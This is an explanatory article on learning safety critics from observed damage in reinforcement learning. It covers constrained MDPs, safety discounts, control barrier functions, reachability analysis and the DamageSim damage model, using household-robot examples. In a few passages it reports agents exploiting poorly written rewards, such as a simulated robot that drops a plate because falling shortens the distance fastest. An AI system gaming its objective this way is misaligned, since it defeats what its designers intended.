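# Learning a safety critic from observed damage in reinforcement learning

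## What a safety critic is and what it learns from

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how much harm will follow if a machine takes a particular action in a particular situation. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Instead of writing rules in advance to prevent harm, designers can train a safety critic on damage that has already happened. When a robot falls or a glass breaks, a sensor or person records it, and the critic learns from these records which actions tend to lead to such damage.

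Most of the examples come from robotics, where mistakes made while learning can cause damage and interrupt training. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. The carton may break, someone has to mop up, and the robot can't continue learning until someone puts the carton back.

### The vocabulary, with a cup and a shelf

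Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup from a counter to a table, past the protruding edge of a shelf. Several times a second, the robot's software reads its sensors and sends a command to the motors. The readings (where the arm is, how fast it moves, how far the cup tilts, how close the shelf is) make up the *state*, and the command is the *action*. The *policy*, now usually a neural network, turns a state into an action, often by giving a probability for each possible action. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has defined for the task, such as 1 when the cup is standing on the table, with a small deduction for every second that passes. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts at the counter and ends when the cup is on the table or on the floor.

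A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

Halfway to the table, the robot has earned almost nothing, so the reward at that moment is a poor guide to how well things are going. A *value function* instead gives the total reward to expect from a state onwards, or from taking a given action in that state, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The robot has to estimate this function from experience. A *critic* is such a learned estimate, used to judge the actions that the policy proposes.

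An ordinary critic estimates future reward. A safety critic uses much the same methods to estimate future harm. The same movement can have both a high estimated reward and a high estimated harm, for example when the fastest route takes a robot close to a shelf it might hit.

### Cost, and a limit on it

*Cost* is the number assigned to harm at a step, kept separate from the reward. It is derived from a *damage signal*, which is any observation that harm has occurred. The simplest damage signal is a *failure indicator*, which is 1 if the state reached is a failure, such as a cup on the floor, and 0 otherwise. A damage signal can also be graded. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a simulation framework for household robots, gives every object a health value that starts at 100 and falls when contact forces, temperature or liquid exceed what the object tolerates.

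With two accounts, a designer can pose a *constrained Markov decision process*: find the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward while its expected cost stays at or below a limit,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \chi .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the cost, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $\chi$ is the limit. The framework is not specific to safety. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treated controllers that balance delays, losses and throughput by optimising one objective while keeping the others within limits. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that incurs several costs and must keep the average of each below its own threshold.

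If the cost is a failure indicator and the episode ends at the first failure, the costs in an episode add up to either 1 or 0, so the expected value of their sum is the probability of failure. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) proved this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* and built their method on it. A limit of $\chi = 0.01$ therefore means that at most one carry in a hundred, on average, may end with a broken cup. Geibel and Wysotzki said they wanted the most value obtainable within a risk that the user accepts, rather than the lowest possible risk, which a robot could achieve by never lifting the cup.

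The obvious way to discourage damage is a *damage penalty*, which subtracts a large number from the reward whenever a cup breaks. Geibel and Wysotzki object with the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. The plant's reward is its yield, and it seems wrong to express an explosion that could kill people in units of yield. Their more practical objection is that with a penalty, nobody knows how much risk remains.

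Suppose the short way past the shelf earns 0.5 more reward than the long way, and breaking a cup subtracts 50. A policy that maximises reward will then take the short way whenever doing so adds less than one percentage point to the chance of breakage. If the designer later doubles the reward for speed, the tolerated risk also doubles, even if the designer is no more willing to see cups broken. In the constrained problem, the designer sets the 1% limit directly, so changing the reward for speed does not change it.

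### Why the critic has to look ahead

Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup swings towards a shelf too fast at step 20. By step 35 it can no longer stop in time. The cup clips the edge of the shelf at step 36 and hits the floor at step 41, when the failure indicator changes from 0 to 1. A safety critic should reject the action at step 20, while the cup is still whole and hasn't hit anything. A classifier trained to recognise broken cups would correctly label step 41, but that is too late to prevent the damage.

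In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train the critic by fitting each estimate to the estimate for the following step. They chose this design because estimating the probability of failing *later* requires carrying the failure signal back through the steps that led up to it. Ordinary supervised learning would be enough if the critic only had to label a single time step. They also apply a *safety discount*, a factor below 1 for every step between the action and the harm, to limit how far back the signal travels.

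The safety discount can affect whether the system allows a dangerous action. Suppose that after step 20 the fall is certain and 21 steps away. The correct estimate at step 20 is about 0.81 with a safety discount of 0.99, but about 0.11 with a discount of 0.9. If the *safety threshold* (the predicted risk above which the system rejects or penalises an action) is 0.2, a system using the 0.9 discount lets the arm swing in, even though the critic's estimate is correct for that discount.

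Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, ran into the same difficulty in experiments. They trained a "fear model", a classifier whose "danger" examples are the states within a fixed number of steps before a catastrophe. They call that number the fear radius. When it was too small, the model predicted danger only in states where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and it did not seem to help. For the cup, a radius of five steps would cover only the collision and the fall.

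All of this requires some damage to learn from. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume only a failure indicator, and they concede that an agent learning only from its own experience must fail a few times. Srinivasan and colleagues want those failures to happen where they are tolerable, such as in simulation, on a slow-moving robot or with a person standing by, so that the critic is ready before the robot takes on a task where failure is serious.

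This plan faces the problem of *distribution shift*, a difference between the states and actions in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. A critic trained on plastic cups at low speed encounters distribution shift when the robot picks up a wine glass or moves faster. It still outputs a number between 0 and 1, and nobody can tell from that number alone that the training data did not cover the situation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues respond with a *conservative critic*, one trained to overestimate risk for actions that the data do not cover. As a result, the robot will reject some actions that would have been harmless.

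### Signal, model and use

Discussions of "learned safety" tend to conflate three separate design decisions: where the information about harm comes from, what (if anything) a model learns from it, and what the system does with the result.

A safety critic's training signal can come from a written rule, a measurement or a person's judgement. A *hand-written constraint* might forbid every position within ten centimetres of a shelf, whether or not a cup would have broken there. A sensor can register an event, such as a fall, or a simulator can compute a force. A person can also look at what happened and label it harmful, which may be the only option when no instrument measures the harm, as with a bad answer from a chatbot.

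In practice the sources blend. Someone has to decide, for example, that a cup on the floor counts as 1 and a scratch on the shelf as 0. Even the physical damage values of Balaji and colleagues depend on load thresholds that a user can set for each part of each object, with lower thresholds for brittle things. Balaji and colleagues also criticize earlier learned-safety methods for typically relying on hand-designed unsafe scenarios or on cost functions made for one task. The criticism seems fair for both the first methods and their imitators, because a critic is given a definition of harm and learns only which actions lead to it.

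A system that learns from damage may have no separate model of harm, a classifier of the present state, or a predictor of future harm, which is the safety critic proper. Balaji and colleagues show an example without a separate model, in which damage feeds into the reward and only the policy learns. Lipton and colleagues' fear model falls between the classifier and the predictor. It classifies states without taking the proposed action as input, but its labels extend back from the harm by the fear radius, so in effect it predicts harm within a fixed window.

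The remaining decision is how to use the harm signal. One option is to subtract it from the reward. The damage penalty described above subtracts the observed harm directly, while Lipton and colleagues subtract the fear model's output multiplied by a constant. A second option is to constrain training, which leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the policy until its predicted harm falls below the limit. A third is to filter actions before they are taken. The policy proposes an action, the critic estimates its risk, and the system blocks it if the risk is above the safety threshold.

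Filters differ in how they replace a rejected action. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of risky actions to zero and sample from the remaining actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample a hundred candidate actions and take the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if its risk is also above the threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues switch to a *recovery policy*, a second policy trained only to lower the critic's risk estimate.

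In their survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández (2015) made a similar distinction between methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The distinction helps show how a critic's errors affect behaviour. If a critic underrates the danger near the shelf, a policy trained under a constraint based on that critic will habitually go too close. A filter based on the same critic will fail to stop individual swings in the very states where the policy needs stopping. Two of the methods in the table use one critic for both purposes, so their two safeguards are not independent.

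| Work | Source of harm information | What the model learns | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | States marked as errors | Probability of reaching an error state | Weighs risk against value in training, up to a threshold |
| Lipton and colleagues | Catastrophes, such as a lost life in a video game | Whether a state lies within the fear radius | Penalty on predicted harm |
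| Srinivasan and colleagues | Failure indicator | Future failure probability | Constraint on training, and filter |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Failure indicator, with recorded examples of failures | Future failure probability | Filter that hands over to a recovery policy |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Failure indicator | Future failure probability, deliberately overestimated | Constraint on training, and filter |
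| Balaji and colleagues | Simulated force, heat and liquid | No separate model of harm | Damage penalty |

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates deep learning. In 2001, Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* defined risk as the probability of entering a "fatal" state, when most work on risk in the field looked at the variance of the reward or its worst outcomes. Variance is a poor measure of this risk because a robot that drops the cup every time is perfectly predictable. Geibel and Wysotzki developed the definition in 2005 and tested it on a simulated tank feeding a distillation column, where the liquid's level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges. In 2016, Lipton and colleagues addressed the tendency of neural networks to forget dangers. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the recent experience on which the network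 trains, so the network forgets it and the agent repeats the mistake. Their fear model therefore keeps a permanent store of dangerous states. In October 2020, three papers, by Srinivasan, Thananjeyan, Bharadhwaj and their respective colleagues, built their methods around a neural-network safety critic. The papers were not all independent, since Srinivasan and Chelsea Finn co-wrote both *Learning to be Safe* and *Recovery RL*, and *Recovery RL* trains its critic the way *Learning to be Safe* proposed. By 2026, Balaji and colleagues were listing learned value functions and recovery policies among the established learning-based approaches to robot safety.

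## Why constraints are hard to write by hand, and what measuring damage replaces

To write a constraint by hand, a designer has to describe harm before it happens, which is usually much harder than recognising it afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues give this as a reason to learn safety rather than write constraints by hand. They argue that anyone can see that a robot has fallen or dropped something, but that it is hard to write a formal condition covering all such states, and a poor one can bias or slow the robot's learning.

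Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm try to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A person can see a spill by glancing at the table. A formula for detecting one would need the positions of sweets hidden from the cameras inside the bag, and predicting one would need a model of how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table push on one another. The researchers instead recorded 1,300 attempts, most of them random movements, labelled by hand which camera frames showed a spill, and trained a classifier on those labels.

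### What rules leave out, and what they forbid

A rule that describes only the harm applies too late to prevent it, as the swinging cup showed. In a simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one unsafe run, a classifier of fallen blocks flagged only the last moment, step 28, when the red blocks were lying flat. But by step 14 the robot had already pushed them too hard for any later action to keep them upright. To rule out step 14 by hand, a designer would have to work out from which tilts and speeds a block can still recover, which is much harder than writing "no block may lie flat".

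Most hand-written constraints in robotics are about distance, such as keeping the arm a set number of centimetres from the shelf. They work for collisions, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that they can't easily express a liquid spill. They also require positions, and a robot that sees through a camera receives only pixels. More sophisticated safety analysis can have the same problem. An earlier method, MORALS, works out the long-term outcomes that follow from a system's states but needs those states as input, and *V-MORALS* (2026) adapts it to camera images. Even when positions are available, a margin chosen for one arm and one cup may be wrong for a longer arm or a full tray.

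Distance rules can also forbid the task. The robot in the block experiment was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks because the task required it. The household tasks of Balaji and colleagues include wiping a counter, which requires steady pressure, and fitting a cereal box onto a shelf that also holds bottles and a wineglass. A rule against touching things would make the wiping impossible, but without it nothing stops the robot from shoving the wineglass off the shelf.

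Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, argue that specifying a cost function and a limit requires a designer to anticipate every possible unsafe behaviour. Balaji and colleagues missed one when they trained a simulated robot to put down a plate. Their reward was based on the plate's distance from its target and didn't account for breakage, so the robot learned to drop the plate because falling closed the distance fastest.

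### Costs that went wrong

The best-documented case comes from self-driving research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications, ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, the researchers could compare the score for a car that stays parked with the score for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

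The other two passed this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much crashing each reward function would tolerate. They looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. To take invented numbers, let staying parked earn 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash $-90$. Then $p$ is 0.9, and a car that crashes on one trip in ten scores as well as one that never leaves the garage. If the trips are 10 km long, that comes to roughly one crash every 95 km. To demand 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to set the crash at about $-100,000$, which is probably not a number that anyone would pick by feel.

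Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by the researchers' rough estimate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The result supports Geibel and Wysotzki's complaint about damage penalties, since apparently nobody had calculated how much risk these ones allowed.

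A practical argument for small penalties is that if the penalty for crashing is too large, a beginner policy may correctly learn not to drive, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value during training, before anyone relies on the result. The teams they surveyed seem to have worked less systematically, since all eight that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory.

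Keeping cost separate from reward avoids having to weigh crashes against progress, but the cost can still be a poor guide. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box while avoiding marked hazards. The cost was positive inside a hazard and zero elsewhere, and the limit on total cost was zero. Robots trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard algorithms for constrained problems, kept entering hazards even after training had settled. Setting the limit below zero stopped this with CPO, though task performance fell sharply, and made little difference with PPO-Lagrangian.

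He and colleagues then wrote a cost function by hand that penalized the robot for every step that brought it closer to a hazard. CPO again stopped violating the constraint but did badly at the task, whereas PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still performed well. They tried further designs by hand, found none good enough, and turned to an automatic search over small neural networks. The cost function it found also penalizes positions right beside a hazard. Both algorithms reached zero violations with it in most test environments, though they earned somewhat less reward than before. A wide safety margin tuned by hand also removed the violations, but it reduced reward much more and required knowing the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it at every step.

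This case is awkward for the whole approach because the original cost was already positive exactly where the harm was. A measured failure indicator would be too, so replacing a written cost with a measured one won't help much without a critic that predicts future harm.

The block task is another example. Nakamura and colleagues trained the robot with a penalty for knocking over a red block and tried a range of weights for the reward terms. The resulting policy still knocked over a block in 36% of 50 runs, because it had learned to lift the green block even when that toppled another.

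### What a written constraint can guarantee

These are cases of badly written constraints, and the best argument for writing constraints by hand comes from control theory, where a well-written one can guarantee safety before anything has broken. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The function is a *control barrier function* if, in every state the analysis covers, the system has some command $u$ available for which

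$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The inequality allows the system to approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly.

Suppose $h$ is the distance between the cup and the shelf minus a ten-centimetre margin, the motor commands set the arm's speed directly, and $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ per second. When $h$ is 30 cm, the cup may approach the shelf at up to 60 cm per second. When $h$ is 5 cm, the limit is 10 cm per second, and when $h$ is zero, the limit is zero.

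Ames and colleagues show that if $h$ is smooth and its slope doesn't vanish at the boundary, any controller that obeys the inequality and doesn't change its commands too abruptly will keep the system in the safe set permanently. They also show that if noise or model error pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) adds conditions under which a system subject to disturbances still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set.

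The method also interferes little with the task. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the command closest to the original controller's among those that satisfy the inequality. Far from the shelf, this usually leaves the command unchanged. A second theorem shows that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then, under the same condition on the slope, $h$ is a control barrier function on that set, so the inequality isn't needlessly strict.

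*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* deals with the states that lead up to harm. The designer specifies only the failure, through a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failed states, and supplies a model $f(s,a)$ that gives the next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method then solves

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from state $s$ onward if it acts as safely as it can. When $V$ is negative, failure is certain whatever the system does. In the cup example, $\ell$ would stay positive until the cup hit the shelf at step 36, but $V$ would already be negative at step 35, when the arm could no longer stop. If the designer has $f$, solving the equation identifies such states, so the designer doesn't have to list them. This is a good answer to the objection that rules must cover the approach to harm as well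 as the harm itself.

$V$ resembles a safety critic, but a critic usually estimates what will happen under a particular policy, while $V$ is defined for the best possible effort to stay safe. More importantly, neither a barrier function nor an exact reachability analysis requires any observed damage. A learned critic needs some failures to learn from, and at a chemical plant like Geibel and Wysotzki's, even a few would be unacceptable.

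All of this depends on knowing the safe set and the dynamics. Balaji and colleagues say these two requirements are why the methods scale poorly to household manipulation, where a robot constantly touches objects that nobody has modelled precisely. Nakamura and colleagues tested how well the guarantee holds when both are learned. They replaced the margin with a classifier and the dynamics with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how camera images will change after an action. In a driving simulation simple enough to solve exactly, they picked 250 starting states from which the exact controller always avoids an obstacle. The version that learned from images avoided it from 240 of them. A version given the true states and margin, which still used reinforcement learning to approximate $V$, avoided it from 246. In the block task, the learned version cut the share of runs with a toppled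 block from 36% to 20%.

The learned version did much better than a penalty, but it no longer gave a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say that even with $V$ solved perfectly, the assurance would hold only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. A hand-written constraint seems clearly preferable to a learned critic when a designer can write down the unsafe states and trusts the model of the system. Keeping an arm out of a fenced-off area meets these conditions, but keeping sweets in a bag doesn't.

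### Measuring damage with DamageSim

Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications they surveyed went against it, for example by penalising lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many driving rewards use a collision penalty chosen by the designer, while others come closer to measuring outcomes by scaling the penalty by the damage done or the speed at impact. The review also finds that no existing standard defines safety in a form that a reward designer could use.

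DamageSim, part of OopsieVerse, tracks damage to household objects. Balaji and colleagues divide each object into *links*, its rigid parts, such as the body and door of a microwave. Each link has a health value out of 100. At every time step, the software adds up the mechanical, thermal and fluid damage to the link and subtracts the total from its health. An object's health equals that of its least healthy link, so a microwave with a ruined door counts as ruined.

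Mechanical damage starts from the contact forces on a link. DamageSim splits each force into a component along the direction in which the link is accelerating and a component at right angles to it. The first captures impacts, as when a falling cup meets the floor. The second captures sustained loads, such as squeezing, which press on an object without moving it much. The software adds up the sizes of the forces in each group, so two fingers that each press with a force of 20 from opposite sides give a sustained force of 40, although the two cancel out as far as motion is concerned. With $F_{\parallel}$ for the impulsive total and $F_{\perp}$ for the sustained total, the load and the damage are

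$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp}, \qquad d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to impacts and to sustained loads (this $\alpha$ is not the one in the barrier function). $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the object tolerates without damage, and the scale $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage accumulates above that load.

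An invented paper cup that withstands knocks better than squeezing might have $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$, a threshold of 30 and a scale of 2. An impulsive force of 10 and a sustained force of 40 give a load of $0.2 \times 10 + 1 \times 40 = 42$. The load exceeds the threshold by 12, so the damage is 24 and the cup's health falls from 100 to 76. If both forces stay the same, its health falls to 52 after the second step and reaches zero after the fifth. The formula doesn't account for step length, so a simulator with shorter steps would crush the cup sooner unless someone also lowered the scale.

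Thermal damage grows with the distance of an object's temperature $T$ from the range it tolerates:

$$d_{\text{therm}} = \begin{cases} \Lambda_{\text{hot}}\,(T - T_{\text{hot}}) & \text{if } T > T_{\text{hot}} \\ \Lambda_{\text{cold}}\,(T_{\text{cold}} - T) & \text{if } T < T_{\text{cold}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Fluid damage depends on $c$, the number of simulated liquid particles touching a link:

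$$d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda_{\text{fluid}} \max(c - C_{\text{fluid}},\, 0).$$

Balaji and colleagues set a laptop to tolerate 20 liquid particles and lose 5 points per step for each additional one, so 30 particles ruin it in two steps. Both formulas work only in OmniGibson, one of the two simulators they support, because the formulas need a simulator that tracks temperatures and liquids.

With these formulas, the designer no longer has to specify where the arm may go. Wiping a counter causes no damage while the load stays below the threshold, and a dropped plate loses health even if nobody foresaw that a robot might drop it. DamageSim also registers the damage when a wine bottle falls behind the furniture, out of the camera's view. Balaji and colleagues report safer behaviour after training on this signal.

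Measuring damage does not capture near misses, though. A plate that slides to the edge of the counter and stops has lost no health, so the signal is the same as for careful handling. The measurement also exists only in simulation. When Balaji and colleagues moved their policies to a physical robot, they could not read objects' health and judged safety by visible signs such as water on a laptop or a toppled bottle.

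### Who sets the thresholds

Users still have to set the thresholds and scales. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of parameters fits every object, and they publish the values they used. The table applies some of those values to the same invented forces as before, 10 impulsive and 40 sustained.

| Object | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Threshold | Scale | Load | Health after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
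| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Wine bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Default values | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 50 | 98 |

The same contact destroys a beer bottle and leaves a wine bottle undamaged. There may be a reason for this, but the difference looks more like somebody's choice than a fact about glass. The default values are more worrying, because a new wineglass that a user left on the defaults would survive 49 steps of treatment that ruins the annotated wineglass immediately. A critic trained on that damage signal would learn that squeezing wineglasses is nearly harmless, and its predictions would match its training data very well.

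The user also makes less visible decisions, such as which objects to track. The published fluid parameters cover only the robot, a camera and a laptop. A crushed egg and a laptop ruined by liquid both have a health of 0, although most people would consider the laptop the greater loss. Even Nakamura and colleagues, who avoided writing a rule for the robot's movements, had to decide how far a block must lean before it counts as fallen.

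The objection is right that the designer still has to specify something, but the specification is now easier. How much force a wineglass can take doesn't depend on whether the robot is washing it or putting it on a shelf, so one annotation serves every task that involves the glass. Balaji and colleagues say that DamageSim works with 1,000 existing tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K collection and 360 from RoboCasa, with few changes once the objects have parameters. They expect language models to take over much of the annotation, but they haven't shown it. A threshold is also easier to check than a rule about movement, because anyone can test the value for the beer bottle by breaking a few bottles.

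I find this reply mostly convincing for physical damage, with one reservation.

 

Balaji and colleagues advise users to start from the values of a similar object and tune them over a few rounds until the results are effective. This is calibration if users judge effectiveness by whether the simulated glass breaks when a real one would. If they judge it by how well the robot learns the task, they are using the trial-and-error design that Knox and colleagues criticised, and the threshold depends more on what worked in training than on how easily the glass breaks.

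The reply also covers only harm that leaves a physical trace. DamageSim's formulas take in only forces, heat and liquid, so no choice of thresholds would make it register a robot filming someone getting dressed, a chatbot insulting a user, or a robot arm that swings towards a child's face and stops a centimetre short. The arm may terrify the child, but every object in the room still has a health of 100. That leaves human labels, and people may disagree about whether there was any harm at all.

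## How a critic is trained from harm, step by step

Once someone decides what counts as harm, training has to turn a record of failures into a risk estimate for every action, including those the robot took long before anything broke. It uses the same method that reinforcement learning uses for rewards, with a few changes.

### The safety Bellman equation

Suppose a robot in state $s$ takes action $a$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Let $T$ be the number of steps until the first failure, with $T=0$ if $s$ is itself a failure. A safety critic estimates

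$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the safety discount and $\gamma^{T}$ counts as zero if no failure ever comes. (Rewards have their own discount, which can be different.) If $\gamma$ were 1, this would be the plain probability of ever failing.

Nobody can observe the whole future of every action, but the definition breaks down into single steps. If $s$ is a failure, the value is 1. If it isn't, the failure is one step further away from $s$ than from the next state $s'$, so the value is $\gamma$ times the value at the next step. The failure indicator $I(s)$, which is 1 or 0, combines the two cases:

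$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues both train their critics on this equation. It is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of one step in terms of the value of the next. The first term accounts for a failure that has already happened. The factor $1-I(s)$ removes the future term after a failure, because the episode ends there. The expectation averages over the states that the action may lead to and the actions $a'$ that the policy may choose next.

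This equation differs from the usual one for rewards by the factor $1-I(s)$. Without it, a broken cup would count again at every step it lay on the floor. With a discount of 0.9, the total would come to 10, which can't be a probability.

### A worked example

The route in the earlier cup example can be reduced to four states: *far* from the shelf, at the *edge* of it, at the *goal*, and *broken*. From far, the short way leads to the edge and the long way to the goal. At the edge, carrying on breaks the cup with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches the goal, while retreating leads back to far. The episode ends when the cup reaches the goal or breaks, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

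The broken state has a value of 1 and the goal a value of 0. So

$$Q(\text{edge, carry on}) = 0.9 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0) = 0.18 .$$

The true probability of breakage is 0.2, and the discount takes off a tenth because the break comes one step later. For a policy that always carries on at the edge, the danger then travels back one more step:

$$Q(\text{far, short way}) = 0.9 \times 0.18 = 0.162 .$$

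The long way from far has a value of 0.

Now add a filter that blocks every action with an estimate above 0.1. Carrying on is out, so a robot at the edge can only retreat. Write $x$ for the value of the short way, and $p$ for the probability that the robot, once back at far, chooses the short way again. Then $x = 0.9 \times Q(\text{edge, retreat})$ and $Q(\text{edge, retreat}) = 0.9\,p\,x$, which gives $x = 0.81\,p\,x$. The only solution is $x=0$. (With a discount of 1 and a robot that always takes the short way again, the equation would read $x=x$, and any number would solve it. A discount below 1 rules this out.)

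| What the robot does after the first step | Value of carrying on at the edge | Value of the short way from far |
|---|---|---|
| Always carries on | 0.18 | 0.162 |
| Chooses at random in both places | 0.18 | 0.102 |
| Obeys the filter | 0.18, so blocked | 0 |

The shelf, the cup and the first movement are the same in all three rows, so the difference in risk comes from the policy the robot follows afterwards. A critic trained on a careless robot's experience therefore gives the wrong risk estimate for a careful one.

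In this example the error does no damage, because the short way is useless to a robot that isn't allowed to carry on from the edge. A policy that kept choosing it would move safely between far and edge until time ran out. But if the robot could also slow down at the edge and pass without risk, a critic trained on data from carrying on without slowing down would still give the short way 0.162, and the filter would block a route that the filtered robot could use safely. Srinivasan and colleagues expect any critic trained on the full history of a learning robot to overestimate risk in this way, because that history includes the robot's random actions at the start. Their algorithm, SQRL, therefore trains its critic on data from the filtered policy.

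### Fitting the equation to recorded steps

The robot doesn't know that the probability at the edge is 0.2. It has only a store of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the state that followed and the failure indicator. Training adjusts the critic's weights $\psi$ to make this squared error small, on average, over the recorded steps:

$$\Big(Q_\psi(s,a) - \big[I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2 .$$

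The part in square brackets is the *target*. If the store holds 100 attempts to carry on at the edge and 20 of them broke the cup, the target is 0.9 in 20 cases and 0 in the other 80. The mean, 0.18, gives the smallest average squared error, which is why squared error suits an estimate of a probability. Even then, the average squared error is about 0.13, because no single number can match outcomes that are partly luck.

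With few records, luck also affects the critic's estimate. About one time in nine, ten attempts at the edge will cause no breakage, and the critic will then learn that carrying on is harmless. For an action that fails 1% of the time, even a hundred attempts will include no failures in more than a third of cases.

Estimates of danger also take time to reach earlier actions. If every estimate starts at 0 and each round of training uses the estimates from the round before, the estimate for the short way is still 0 when the estimate for carrying on first rises to 0.18. It rises to 0.162 one round later. When the arm swings towards the shelf at step 20 and drops the cup at step 41, the drop takes about twenty rounds to affect the estimate for the swing.

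The bar on $\bar Q$ marks a *target network*, a delayed copy of the critic. The target includes the critic's own estimates, so without the copy, each adjustment to the critic would also move the target, and errors could build on each other and push the estimates up. Thananjeyan and colleagues usually move the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, so it takes about 140 updates to close half of any gap. They also train two critics, use the higher of the two risk estimates, and pass the output through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1.

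Before the robot attempts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recorded steps in which a simple hand-made controller deliberately causes failures, for example by steering towards the nearest obstacle. For the simulated task of lifting one block from among others, there are 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contain a toppled block. The critic and the policy then continue training on the robot's own experience.

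SQRL collects data in a loop, in a practice environment where failures are tolerable. The robot first acts without the filter for a while and trains its task policy on everything that happens. It then runs a few episodes with the filter on and saves them in a separate, smaller store of recent experience, which is the only data used to train the critic. In these episodes, the robot picks actions that score just below the safety threshold, so that it keeps testing the boundary. Otherwise the filter would stop the critic from getting new information, since a blocked action produces no data.

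The answer depends on which policy supplies the next action $a'$ in the target. Srinivasan and colleagues use the filtered policy in their theory but the unfiltered policy in their code. They made this change because the untrained critic rated most actions as dangerous, so the filter rejected most of the safe ones. In the cup example, using the unfiltered policy returns the short way's value to 0.162 whenever that policy would carry on at the edge, no matter which policy collected the data. The published algorithm is therefore more pessimistic than the equation it approximates, and how much more depends on how dangerous the unfiltered policy's actions still are.

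### What the safety discount hides

A failure that is certain to happen $n$ steps ahead has a value of $\gamma^n$. With a discount of 0.9, this value is below 0.05 when the failure is more than 28 steps ahead. Published work uses much lower discounts. The table shows how far ahead a certain failure can be and still have a value above the threshold.

| Critic | Safety discount | Safety threshold | Furthest certain failure above the threshold |
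|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the text | 0.9 | 0.05 | 28 steps |
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, simulated maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
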